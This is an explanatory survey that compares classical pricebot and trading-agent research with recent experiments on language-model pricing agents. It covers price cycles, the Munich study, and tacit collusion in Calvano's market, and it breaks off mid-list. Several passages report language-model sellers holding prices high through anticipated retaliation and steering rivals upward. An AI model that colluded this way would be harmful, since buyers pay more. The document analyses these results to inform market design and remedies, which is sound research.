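# Classical findings about trading agents and whether they reappear in markets of language-model agents

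## The two bodies of research and how to compare them

A trading agent is a computer program that buys or sells on behalf of a person or a firm. Researchers began building such programs in the mid-1990s, as shops moved onto the web, and for about twenty years they recorded what happened when the programs interacted in markets. Each of these *classical agents* had a fixed task, a hand-written or narrowly trained strategy, and a numerical goal. Since 2023, and mostly in 2025 and 2026, researchers have run similar experiments with agents built on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a *language-model agent*, the model decides what to do next, such as search, send a message, make an offer or pay.

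Several of the classical findings came with a remedy, often a change in the rules of the market. Designers of markets for language-model agents would like to know which of those remedies still work.

### Trading agents before language models

Much of the early work came out of IBM. *Shopbots and Pricebots*, by Greenwald and Kephart, describes two sorts of program. A shopbot collects and compares sellers' prices for a buyer; BargainFinder, which went online on 30 June 1995, did this for music CDs. A pricebot sets and changes a seller's price automatically. The bookseller books.com already had a program that, when a customer showed interest in a title, looked up the price at Amazon, Borders and Barnes & Noble and slightly undercut the lowest, typically by 1% of the retail price. The IBM group built a model market to find out what happens when many sellers automate their prices at once.

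The Trading Agent Competition (TAC), first held in July 2000, was a way around a practical problem. Firms with successful trading programs kept them secret, and a researcher who wrote every agent in a test market had more or less chosen the result. So each team entered its own agent in a common game. As Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues (2002) describe it in *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition*, eight agents played the part of travel agents, each with eight clients, and traded flights, hotel rooms and event tickets in 28 simultaneous auctions over twelve minutes. For every client with a complete trip the agent earned

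*utility = 1000 − travel penalty + hotel bonus + fun bonus*

The travel penalty was 100 for each day the trip missed the client's preferred dates. The hotel bonus was the client's value for the better of two hotels, and the fun bonus was the total value of the event tickets. The agent's score was its clients' total utility minus what it spent.

Greenwald and Stone's *Autonomous Bidding Agents* lists the preferences of eight clients from one game. Six numbers fully described client 1: a preferred arrival on day 2 and departure on day 5, and values of 73 for the better hotel, 175 for a Red Sox game, 34 for the symphony and 24 for the theatre. If the agent sent this client home a day early, after a stay in the better hotel and one Red Sox game, the trip would be worth 1000 − 100 + 73 + 175 = 1,148. If the trip cost 700, it would add 448 to the score.

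Other researchers automated haggling. In Kasbah, a marketplace from the MIT Media Lab, people used agents that negotiated one on one to buy or sell physical goods. Amazon's auction site had a simpler program, Bid-Click, which took a minimum and a maximum from the bidder and raised the bid step by step until it won or reached the maximum. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000), a survey of the IBM work, mentions both.

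All these programs could take in little of what goes on in a human market. Wellman's group notes that a trading agent's messages typically consisted of offers to exchange standardised goods for standardised currency. A rival therefore could not use language to persuade a TAC agent. The most elaborate shopbots of 1999 asked buyers questions, for instance about digital cameras, but only from a prepared series. Kephart and colleagues expected software agents to be faster than people and perhaps more expert at narrow tasks, but less flexible. They added in a footnote that banner advertising would not fund an economy of agents unless the agents learned to read ads, and that it was unclear why anyone would teach them to.

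### Four terms from economics

A *reservation price* is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If Ann would pay up to $100 for a used bicycle and Ben would sell his for $60 or more, their reservation prices are $100 and $60.

The *surplus* is the $40 gap between Ann's maximum of $100 and Ben's minimum of $60. The price they agree on determines how they split it. At $90, Ben gains $30 and Ann gains $10. If Ben's minimum were $110, there would be no surplus and no reason to trade.

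A reservation price can be hard to determine when goods are valued as a bundle. In TAC, a flight out was worthless without a flight back. Once an agent had bought a client's flights, the last missing hotel room was in one sense worth as much as the whole trip. Several agents bid on that basis in 2000, and hotel prices rose sharply.

The *competitive price* is the price at which no seller can gain by changing only its own price, when sellers set prices just once. Suppose two shops sell the same book, which costs each of them $5, to buyers who always compare prices and would pay up to $10. If one shop asks $8, the other can take every customer by asking $7.99. Undercutting remains profitable until the price falls to about $5, which is the competitive price. Economists call this setting *Bertrand competition*. Greenwald and Kephart show that if all buyers instead chose a shop at random, both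 shops would charge the full $10.

Comparing prices used to be slow. Kephart and colleagues spent about five minutes looking for a Harry Potter book by hand at three large online shops and found a price difference of one cent, $8.97 against $8.98. A shopbot then listed some fifty combinations of seller and shipping in twenty seconds, the cheapest at $8.47. Even if every customer compares prices, the competitive price lies above cost when goods differ, because some customers will stay with the product they like. A price above cost therefore doesn't prove that competition has failed. The right benchmark is the competitive price for that particular market.

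In a *double auction*, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. Suppose three buyers have reservation prices of $10, $8 and $5, and three sellers have reservation prices of $4, $6 and $9. At a price of $7, the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, for a total surplus of (10 + 8) − (4 + 6) = $8, the most this market can yield. If the $10 buyer instead trades with the $9 seller and the $8 buyer with the $4 seller, there are still two trades, but the surplus is only $5. TAC agents traded event tickets in double auctions that ran continuously, so they could buy and sell at any moment.

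### How a language-model agent trades

A developer starts the agent with a prompt, a text that sets out its role, goal, limits and the tools it may use. Tools are ordinary software, such as a product search or a payment form. To use one, the model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, such as a search for used road bicycles with a maximum price of $100. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces the next step, which may be another search, a message to a seller, an offer or a payment. This repeats until the agent buys or stops.

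Sellers' agents work the same way. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), a pricing agent consists of a prompt, an interface that supplies the market's history, and a field for plans and insights that serves as a written memory of earlier pricing decisions.

Much of the text that enters this loop comes from other parties: product descriptions, reviews, a seller's reply. This is also true of agents now in use. According to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of data from a company that screens merchants' orders for fraud, 80% of the orders that agents placed on its network in the week of 23 November 2026 went through the store's own web pages, where the agent browses, fills in the forms and pays much as a shopper would. The other 20% used a checkout protocol, a standard channel through which the store hands its checkout to the agent. Most of these orders were therefore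 placed on pages made for human shoppers, advertising included. The premise of the IBM footnote no longer holds, because agents that can read text can read ads without being given a special ability to do so.

The *mandate*, meaning the goals and limits a person has given the agent, is also text now. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, contrasts this with older recommendation software, which takes inputs in a fixed form and works only in the setting it was trained for. An agent that takes natural language can accept any request, but the person may be unable to state their preferences fully, or the agent may misread what they did state. A TAC agent could not fail in either of these ways. The risk grows with the number of things the person cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer cares about the commute, the schools,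 the layout, the neighbourhood and much else.

Visa's test of 22 shopping agents in autumn 2026 gives some idea of how often this goes wrong. Each agent made 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents misunderstood preferences or failed to ask useful questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. A shopbot with a fixed questionnaire that included that question might have done better on that point.

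### What economists expect, and what agents buy so far

Shahidi and colleagues offer the broadest set of forecasts about such agents as market participants. They start from transaction costs, the expense of finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side delivers. Agents could do much of this work for very little money. Easier search would move demand towards better value, and firms that profit from customers' mistakes, for example by selling phone contracts that don't fit the customer's usage, would earn less. Bargaining would also change. Standard models assume that people want to finish because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited only by computing power and can keep many negotiations open for months.

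The chapter's claims about prices are more cautious. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists expected it to eliminate them. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, and agents that match buyers more closely to particular products may strengthen that effect. Firms may also respond with *obfuscation*, making the true price or quality hard to find or compare. And actions that suit each user may congest the market for everyone, as when job applications become so easy to write that employers receive more than they can handle. The chapter leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

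Shahidi and colleagues think that sophisticated agents would probably resist nudges and any advertising that carries no information. This forecast looks less reliable than the others because it assumes that the agents choose rationally, which experiments can check.

Forecasts in this field have a mixed record. In 2000 Kephart and colleagues expected the economy to be "bustling with billions" of autonomous trading agents within a decade. In late 2026 the volumes are still small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe, a large payment processor, recorded about $20 million of orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Over the same four days a year earlier, businesses on Stripe took more than $40 billion in 578 million transactions, according to FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion*.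 The agents' orders equal about 0.05% of that total, though the two figures come from different years. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) also puts purchases by autonomous agents below 1% of transactions, despite a surge in visits that began with an AI assistant.

Agent buying is growing fast from almost nothing. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called it "a three-month-old technology", and Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. The buying is also concentrated, with Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT placing 90% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November. A quirk in Muse would appear in about half of all agent orders on that network, whereas in TAC each team wrote its own agent, so one team's mistake was confined to its own agent.

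### Three kinds of evidence

With so little trade to observe, most of what anyone knows about language-model agents in markets comes from experiments. They fall into three groups.

Some researchers use language models as the traders in a textbook market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* does this with Bertrand pricing. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) gives buyer and seller agents reservation prices and measures, among other things, what share of their orders leads to a trade. Theory gives the competitive price or the maximum surplus in advance, so deviations are easy to see, and classical agents have often played the same game. However, these markets are not very realistic, because the agents have little to read and few ways to act.

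Simulated marketplaces add the missing parts, including agents that can describe, persuade and misunderstand. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment, published through Microsoft's code repository, for studying two-sided markets in which agents search and transact for customers and businesses. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate and complete a consumer purchase without human help. But the customers and their needs are invented, and with so many components it is harder to tell which one produced an odd result.

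A few experiments involve real goods and real owners. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's employees. People in these markets can say afterwards whether they like what they got, evidence that no simulation can provide. But the markets are small, and the participants are not typical shoppers.

### Same pattern or same cause

When an old finding turns up again in one of these experiments, it may have recurred in either of two senses. The *pattern* recurs if the market outcome is the same, whatever produces it. The *cause* recurs if the outcome also comes about for the same reason. Only in that second case is there reason to expect the old remedy to work. An invented example:

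- A classical agent bids in the last second because waiting is free and hides its intentions. Closing the auction at a random moment makes it bid early.
- A language-model agent bids in the last second because it needs that long to compose a bid. Closing the auction at a random moment makes it miss the sale.

Someone who saw only the times of the bids could not tell these two markets apart.

Establishing what caused an outcome was fairly easy with classical agents, since the researcher had usually written the strategy or could ask whoever had. A language model's strategy is encoded in billions of trained parameters, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that drive its choices. The experimenter therefore has to change one thing at a time (the prompt, the model, the information on display or the rules of the market) and see whether the outcome disappears. Even when both kinds of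 agent adapt to their rivals, they may do so differently. *How language model agents reshape price competition* distinguishes a fixed rule that updates on past profits from an agent that can also reason in words about how a competitor will respond. Both could arrive at the same price, but a remedy aimed at the updating rule might not work on an agent that reasons.

The cause of a result also affects how long the result will remain valid. A result caused by the rules of the market or the incentives of the traders should outlast any particular model. One caused by a single model's training may disappear in the next release, and many of the published experiments used models that their developers have since replaced.

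## Price wars and price cycles

When the IBM group let five pricebots compete in its model market, prices never settled. The sellers undercut one another in small steps until one jumped back to the highest price. The others then raised their prices too, and the undercutting began again. Economists call this *price cycle* an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described one in 1897.

Language-model sellers have also produced price cycles. The IBM model shows exactly why a pricebot sharply raises its price again, which helps in judging whether language-model sellers' prices cycle for the same reason.

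### Buyers who do not compare

The model has a few sellers, many more buyers and one standard good. All sellers have the same cost per unit, and all buyers have the same reservation price. Buyers differ only in how many prices they check. Some pick a seller at random, some compare two randomly chosen sellers, and the rest use a shopbot to compare all of them.

Kephart and Greenwald (2001) show in *Shopbot Economics* that no set of fixed prices is stable when some buyers choose a seller at random and others compare prices. When two sellers charge the same price above cost, either can win customers from the other by charging slightly less. When all prices differ, the cheapest seller can raise its price to just below the next-lowest price without losing a customer.

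This market does have an equilibrium in which sellers set prices at random, so its competitive price is a range. Each seller draws its price from that range, and every price in it earns the same on average, so no seller gains by favouring one.

Greenwald and Kephart simulated a case with five sellers, a cost of 0.5 and buyers who would pay up to 1. A quarter of the buyers took a random seller, half compared two and a quarter compared all five. The cheapest seller then serves half of the market:

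- 0.25 × 1/5 = 0.05 from buyers who choose at random;
- 0.50 × 2/5 = 0.20 from buyers who compare two sellers, since the cheapest seller appears in two of every five pairs and wins each time;
- 0.25 from buyers who compare everyone.

At a price *p*, this seller earns 0.5 × (*p* − 0.5) per unit sold in the whole market. The most expensive seller loses every price comparison and sells only to its random buyers, who make up 0.05 of the market. Its best price is therefore 1, which earns it 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

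In equilibrium, every price that sellers charge must earn the same average profit as a price of 1, which is 0.025. A seller charging the lowest price, *p*, sells to half of the market, so 0.5 × (*p* − 0.5) = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.55. By Kephart and Greenwald's formula, half of all prices lie between 0.55 and about 0.65.

### Four pricing rules

The *game-theoretic* rule draws prices from this equilibrium spread. It requires knowing the buyer shares and does not use rivals' current prices.

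A seller using the *myopically optimal* rule, or "myoptimal" for short, sets the price that earns the most given its rivals' current prices, as if those would never change. That price is always either the maximum price or just below some rival's price (by 0.002 in the simulations), so it is easy to calculate, but the seller has to know the buyer shares and every rival's price.

A *derivative follower* sets its price using only its own past prices and profits. It changes its price by a small random amount, continues in the same direction while its profit rises, and reverses direction when its profit falls.

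*No-regret* rules are learning algorithms that bring a seller's average regret down to zero in the long run. Regret is the extra profit the seller would have made, in hindsight, with a better way of choosing prices. The algorithm tries every price now and then and uses the profitable ones more often. Greenwald and Kephart tested two versions. One compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by always charging the best single price. The other is stricter and compares it with what the seller would have earned by replacing one particular price with another every time it used it.

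The table shows the results when all five sellers used the same rule. The last column follows from the five sellers' profits, which add up to the average price paid minus the cost of 0.5.

| Rule used by all five sellers | Average profit per seller | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | 0.025 | 0.63 |
| Myoptimal | 0.0524 | 0.76 |
| Derivative-following | 0.0733 | 0.87 |
| Perfect cartel, for comparison | 0.1 | 1.00 |

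The derivative followers, which had the least information of the sellers, earned the most. Greenwald and Kephart explain this with the case of two derivative followers that undercut each other in turn. If both change their prices at the same speed, each attracts the bargain hunters about half the time, whatever the price level. Profit then depends only on the price, so the two sellers raise their prices more often than they cut them.

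However, a group of derivative followers is easy to exploit. In the same five-seller market, a single myoptimal seller among four derivative followers earned 0.1209, more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit, and the other four fell to 0.0523. Kephart and colleagues compare the choice of rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each seller gains by switching to the myoptimal rule but all earn less once everyone has switched.

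Greenwald and Kephart tested the no-regret rules with only two sellers, in a market where 75% of buyers compared all sellers' prices and 25% chose a seller at random. Under the version that measures regret against the best single price, prices swung between the top and the bottom of the range in ever longer cycles. Giving old results less weight produced short price wars instead. Under the stricter version, prices settled into the equilibrium spread.

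### How a price war unfolds

Suppose all five sellers use the myoptimal rule and start with prices near 1. The next seller to reset its price undercuts its cheapest rival by 0.002 and captures half of the market, and the seller after that does the same. Prices fall in a nearly straight line, and the cheapest seller's profit shrinks from almost 0.25 when prices are near 1 to 0.125 at a price of 0.75 and 0.025 at a price of 0.55.

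At this point, a seller that undercut again would earn slightly less than 0.025. It can earn exactly 0.025 by charging 1 and selling only to the buyers who never compare prices, so it raises its price to 1. The sellers that move next gain even more by raising theirs. The second can charge just under 1, win every comparison with the first, and earn about 0.05. The last seller still near 0.55 can raise its price to just below the others, keep its half of the market, and earn almost ten times as much as before. Then a rival undercuts it and the next cycle begins.

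If prices fall steadily from 1 to 0.55, they average 0.775, which would give each seller a profit of 0.055. The simulated sellers earned 0.0524, about twice the equilibrium profit of 0.025, so buyers are worse off in the price war than in equilibrium. The lowest price is 0.55 in both cases, but half of equilibrium prices are below 0.65, while prices in the cycle are that low only about a fifth of the time.

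Sellers in such a market can earn much more by repricing faster than their rivals. Greenwald and Kephart let one of five myoptimal sellers reset its price five times as often as the others, in a market where 75% of buyers compared all five prices. The fast seller earned 0.1111 and the slow ones 0.0351 each, because it undercut its rivals far more often than they undercut it. Greenwald and Kephart expected sellers to compete by repricing faster and faster.

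The cycle continues because of the buyers who choose at random. They guarantee every seller 5% of the market even at the maximum price, so a seller always earns more by charging that price than by selling at cost. Similarly, the sellers in Edgeworth's original cycle had limited capacity, so an expensive seller kept the customers that the cheap one could not serve.

Getting more buyers to compare prices does little to lower the cycle's prices unless every buyer does so. Suppose the share of random buyers falls from 25% to 5%, with 50% still comparing two sellers and the rest comparing all five. Equilibrium profit falls by four fifths, but the cycle's lowest price falls only from 0.55 to about 0.51, and its average price from 0.775 to about 0.75. As long as any random buyers remain, jumping to the top price still earns a profit from them, so myoptimal sellers keep doing it and the average stays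 near the middle of the range.

### Language models in a market where everyone compares

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, a group at the Technical University of Munich tested language models in such a market. Two sellers each have a cost of 0.10 per unit and set their prices simultaneously each period. The cheaper seller sells all 1,000 units if its price is at most 0.36, and sellers with equal prices split the sales. There are no random buyers, so a seller with the higher price earns nothing.

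Most of the algorithms in the study choose from 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart. The competitive prices among these are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. If both sellers charge 0.126, each earns 13. A seller that cut its price to 0.113 would take the whole market but still earn 13, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If both charge 0.139, each earns 19.5, but a seller that cut its price to 0.126 would earn 26, so 0.139 is not stable.

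The language model, usually Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sets prices in one of five set-ups, which the researchers call deployments and label with codes. The first letter of each code shows whether the model names one price (P) or gives probabilities for the 21 prices (D), which a program uses to draw a price. The second letter shows whether the prompt lists every past period as a raw history (R) or summarizes how each price performed (S). The number is the interval between decisions.

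| Code | Model's output | Market history in the prompt | Periods between decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-R-1 | One price | Last 100 periods, raw | 1 |
| P-S-1 | One price | Last 100 periods, summarised | 1 |
| D-S-1 | Probabilities | Last 100 periods, summarised | 1 |
| D-S-25 | Probabilities | Last 75 periods, summarised | 25 |
| D-S-50 | Probabilities | Last 150 periods, summarised | 50 |

The P-R-1 set-up follows an earlier study of collusion between language models, and its prompt includes the rival's past prices. The P-S-1 and D-S-1 agents receive those prices in only some experiments, and the D-S-25 and D-S-50 agents never receive them. D-S-25 has a neutral prompt, and the other four prompts tell the model to put long-run profit first. All the prompts tell the agents not to communicate with competitors.

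The long intervals limit spending on model calls. Every decision requires a paid call, which could cost too much for low-value goods. A language-model seller in a repricing race would pay for another call with each move.

### The benchmark, and how D-S-25 beats it

The researchers first ran seven ordinary pricing algorithms in this market, in all 28 possible pairings, for ten million periods. In 25 pairings, the price ended in the competitive range. The other three all involved UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has rarely tried, or PPO, a reinforcement learner that aims for cumulative profit.

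Exp3, one of the seven, belongs to the same family as the no-regret rule that cycled endlessly in the IBM market, but here two Exp3 sellers settle at 0.126. This fits the idea that random buyers keep a cycle going, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

Some of these algorithms learn only from their own sales, and their markets took a median of about 640,000 periods to become competitive. An algorithm that also receives its rival's price can work out what it would have earned at every other price. Two such algorithms settled within 10,000 periods.

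D-S-25 exploits this slowness. Against Exp3, UCB, PPO and a fourth learner, BM-RM, it earned between 71 and 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, averaged over ten runs for each opponent. It did so by charging less, and its price was the lower one 57 to 60% of the time in the last 200 periods. The learners were still trying out high prices, which D-S-25 could undercut at a profit. Buyers kept 72 to 84% of the surplus in these markets. The result covers only the early part of the contest, which the learners would need far longer to settle, and D-S-25 did not face the faster algorithms that use the rival's price.

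To test whether this behaviour requires a language model, the researchers wrote a formula that imitates D-S-25. It puts more than half of its weight on the agent's own recent prices and the rest on prices that have recently made a profit. It also restricts, but does not rule out, prices above the current one. When the formula took the agent's place in 70 games, its final price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the other simple rules they tried. In this set-up, the language model behaves much like a classical pricebot that learns from its own profits. Unlike the IBM derivative followers, it drifts down, because it restricts only price increases.

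### What the prompt reveals about the rival

When two D-S-25 agents competed, the price fell to 0.113 and buyers kept 95% of the surplus. With two P-R-1 agents, which used the same language model in the same market, the price averaged 0.322 and buyers kept 15%.

The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the researchers started from P-R-1 and changed its parts separately and in combination. They tested these versions in another market, where the sellers' products differ and a seller that raises its price loses only some of its customers. On the scale below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Each figure is an average of five runs.

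| Change to P-R-1 | Price level |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Choose from 21 listed prices | 1.09 |
| Give probabilities for the 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Hide the rival's prices | 0.56 |
| Summarise the history | 0.53 |
| Hide the rival's prices and summarise the history | 0.31 |
| Both of these, and give probabilities | 0.24 |
| All of these, with a decision every 50 periods | 0.14 |

The information in the prompt matters, while the form of the answer makes little difference. A shorter history doesn't help either. With a raw record of only five periods and a choice of listed prices, the level was 1.13. The effect of hiding the rival's prices is less certain than its average suggests, since the five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, and the highest was no different from an unchanged P-R-1 market.

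### Cycles in mixed markets

Real sellers would not all use the same set-up, so the researchers returned to the market with identical goods and paired a P-R-1 agent with a D-S-1 agent. They ran this market once with the rival's prices in the D-S-1 agent's prompt and once without them. The P-R-1 agent received its rival's prices in both runs.

When prices were visible, they were low and unsteady for about 45 periods and then settled into a stable pattern. In the last 100 periods, the P-R-1 agent always charged the maximum of 0.36. The D-S-1 agent matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less and took every sale. Buyers paid an average of 0.356, and the D-S-1 agent earned 66% of the profit. The researchers call this a high-price lock-in.

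A price cycle appeared when the prices were hidden from the D-S-1 agent. The P-R-1 agent charged a high price and sold little, while the D-S-1 agent kept selling, so its price rose slowly. Every so often the P-R-1 agent cut its price below the D-S-1 agent's, briefly took the market and then raised its price again. The researchers call this pattern *anchor-and-harvest*, in which one high price serves as an anchor and a seller just below it harvests the demand. Buyers paid 0.26 on average in the last 100 periods, and the D-S-1 agent earned 71% of the profit.

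Sellers kept about 61% of the surplus in this cycle, compared with about 52% in the IBM price war. One seller here kept its price near the top of the range for long periods, with brief cuts, whereas the IBM sellers lowered their prices to the bottom in hundreds of tiny steps before any of them raised its price sharply.

A market of three P-R-1 agents looked more like the classical case. The price repeatedly fell towards the competitive range, then one agent restored a high price and the others undercut it. The average at the end was again 0.26. With four P-R-1 agents, early attempts to raise the price failed, but from period 74 all four charged the maximum. Two P-R-1 agents built on another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, also alternated between restoring and undercutting a high price and averaged 0.29.

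Each of these mixed and multi-seller results comes from a single run of 300 periods, so they show that such cycles can happen but not how often. The difference between three sellers and four may be due to chance.

### Why a language-model seller goes back up

Prices fall for the same reason in both markets: the cheaper seller wins customers from the other. They jump back up for different reasons. A myoptimal pricebot raises its price because the random buyers make the higher price the most profitable at that moment. In the Munich market, a seller that jumps above its rival immediately earns nothing. A myoptimal seller there would stay at the bottom, because even half of the sales at 0.113 earn more than no sales at 0.36. Jumping can be profitable only if the rival later raises its price too.

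The P-R-1 agent's games against simple rules suggest that it exploits this possibility. One rule always charged one step less than the agent's last price, much as the books.com program undercut its competitors. The agent responded by returning to the maximum price every five periods and then lowering its price ahead of the rule. It gave up roughly one period's sales in five, but this brought the rule back to a high price, and the agent collected 84% of the profit. Another rule raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. The agent matched this rule's price from the third period on, so both kept selling, and by period 21 both charged the maximum.

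The agent also raised its price when doing so was not profitable. Against full-information regret matching, an algorithm that uses the rival's prices, it jumped from near cost to the maximum price and stayed there for 45 periods, although its opponent did not follow. No rule that maximises current profit would keep the price that high.

The notes the agents keep as written memory fit this reading. The researchers searched them for set phrases and found language about the rival, such as retaliation, price wars or resetting the price, in 94% of P-R-1 notes and 34% of D-S-25 notes. The P-R-1 agent often wrote that an undercut would be profitable now but would lead the rival to lower its price afterwards. In the D-S-25 notes, 98% discussed which of the agent's own prices had sold and which had failed.

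The researchers warn that the notes may be incomplete or unfaithful explanations of the model's decisions, and they treat them as behaviour that has to be checked against prices. The model is prompted in P-R-1 to explore many pricing strategies, so a jump to the maximum could instead be exploration that the model then describes in the language of business strategy.

The experiments with changed prompts help only partly. When the researchers summarised the history and hid the rival's prices, the notes contained almost no mention of the rival and prices fell. But the change in the prompt could have affected the notes and the prices separately. The written memory stayed in place throughout, so it remains unknown whether prices would differ without it. A useful next step would be to run the mixed market many times, with and without the notes and the instruction to explore.

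Economic theory allows for price cycles that depend on anticipation. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that prices can cycle in equilibrium when two forward-looking sellers of identical goods take turns setting them, even without captive buyers. The Munich researchers don't claim that their cycles are such equilibria, since they did not test whether either agent could have gained by pricing differently.

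The price cycle has therefore recurred without its classical cause in a few single runs. In the Munich market, it occurred even though every buyer compares offers, which is the classical remedy.

Hiding sellers' prices from one another lowered prices between identical P-R-1 agents. In the mixed market it turned a lock-in at 0.356 into a cycle at 0.26, which is still more than twice the competitive price. With classical pricebots, hiding prices might even make buyers pay more. A seller that can't see its rivals' prices can't use the myoptimal rule, and buyers paid more when sellers used the derivative-following rule, which doesn't need those prices.

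If the jumps are attempts to steer a rival, they should fail against a seller that doesn't follow them. This is roughly what happened when the P-R-1 agent competed with coin betting, another algorithm that uses the rival's prices. Coin betting stayed one or two steps below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent abandoned its high prices, and both prices fell to about 0.19. That was a single run, but *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports evidence from repeated runs in the market with differing products. There, on the scale from 0 to 1, the P-R-1 agent's price averaged 1.11 against a copy of itself and 0.04 in five runs against full-information regret matching.

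## Prices that stay high without an agreement

The myoptimal pricebots in the IBM market undercut one another because each set its price as if its rivals' prices would never change. Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart built pricebots that predict how a competitor will respond. In *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in an economy of software agents* (1998), they report that even the smallest amount of this lookahead could sharply reduce price wars or end them.

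A seller that tries to predict its rival's response faces an endless regress, because that response depends on what the rival predicts about the seller, which depends on what the seller predicts about the rival, and so on. Tesauro and Kephart stopped this regress with two borrowed methods. The first, taken from chess programs, searches a fixed number of moves ahead. The second, dynamic programming, calculates the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.

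### Why a seller that expects retaliation stops undercutting

In the earlier example of the two bookshops, each copy costs the shop $5 and buyers would pay up to $10. Suppose 100 buyers come each day and both shops charge $10.

- Each shop sells 50 books and earns $250 a day.
- A shop that cuts its price to $9.99 sells all 100 books and earns $499 that day. A myoptimal seller looks no further, so it cuts.
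- A seller with foresight also considers the following days. If the other shop retaliates by cutting its price to about $5 and leaving it there, both shops earn almost nothing from then on.
- Over three days, undercutting earns about $499 and leaving the price at $10 earns $750.

The seller with foresight therefore keeps its price at $10. If its rival makes the same calculation, neither shop cuts its price, even though they have made no agreement and exchanged no messages. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, as opposed to explicit collusion, in which sellers agree on a price. In both cases buyers pay more than they would under competition, here $500 a day more.

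The result depends on patience. Suppose a seller values each day's profit at a fraction *δ* of the previous day's. If retaliation lasts for ever, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

*δ ≥ (profit from undercutting − profit at the high price) / (profit from undercutting − profit after retaliation)*

For the bookshops, this is (499 − 250) / (499 − 0), or about 0.5. A shop that values a dollar tomorrow at 50 cents or more today keeps its price high.

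Kephart and colleagues measured how much sellers gain from foresight. They used *Q-learning*, in which a seller builds a table by trial and error. For each price the rival might charge, the table lists the long-run profit to expect from each of the seller's own prices. The market had two sellers with zero costs, whose combined profit was at most 0.25.

Two myoptimal sellers together earned 71% of this maximum. A Q-learner paired with a myoptimal seller undercut it as usual until the price reached 0.196, then dropped its own price to 0.037. The myoptimal seller then gained by raising its price to 0.5, the best price for a cartel, and the Q-learner could start undercutting from there. Skipping the low part of the cycle raised the pair's profit to 87% of the maximum, and both sellers earned more than before. With two Q-learners, prices never fell below 0.44 and profits reached 97%. In both cases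 the sellers still undercut each other, but foresight removed the part of the cycle in which buyers got a good price.

Kephart nevertheless thought that economies of agents might have many more price wars than human economies. He argued that a program may have too little information about its rivals to predict what they will do, and that the prediction may be infeasible to compute even with perfect information.

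### The dispute over Q-learning

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors made Q-learning the standard example of tacit collusion between algorithms. Their sellers set prices based on the previous period's prices and learned from their own profits. Prices settled above the competitive level. After a price cut, the sellers charged low prices for several periods and then returned to the high price, although nobody had programmed them to retaliate.

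*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews the objections. Some researchers showed that high prices can result from too little exploration, since a seller that rarely tries a lower price may never learn that it would earn more. Others traced high prices to the structure of the learning rule, or found that the outcome depends on whether the algorithm learns what it would have earned at other prices. In the Munich benchmark, most pairings of algorithms ended at competitive prices, which also suggests that the result depends on the algorithm.

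Training time is a more practical objection. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Q-learning sellers to Calvano's standard, under which learning is complete only when each seller's preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. A shop that reprices once an hour would need more than eleven years to meet that standard. The table of values each seller has to learn also grows quickly with the number of sellers. With 20 possible prices, two sellers can produce 400 combinations of prices and five sellers 3.2 million.

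Lee cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with tacit collusion, though we can't tell from margins alone how the software set its prices.

### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in Calvano's market. It has two sellers, whose products differ and cost 1 per unit each. Seller 1's share of the potential buyers is

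*e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)))*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two prices and the 1 stands for people who buy nothing.

The competitive price is 1.47, at which each seller serves 47% of the potential buyers. The monopoly price, which maximizes joint profit, is 1.92. At that price each seller serves only 37% of the potential buyers but earns about 50% more. Here too, if one seller charges the monopoly price, the other can raise its own profit by 21% by undercutting to 1.66, which cuts the first seller's profit by 40%. By the patience formula, a seller will not undercut if *δ* is at least 0.39.

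Each seller was an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its prompt contained its own sales and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with plans and insights it had written earlier. The prompt did not reveal the demand formula and said nothing about collusion, retaliation or price wars. It made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore many strategies. Fish and colleagues then varied the rest of the instruction:

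- The first version, P1, told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability.
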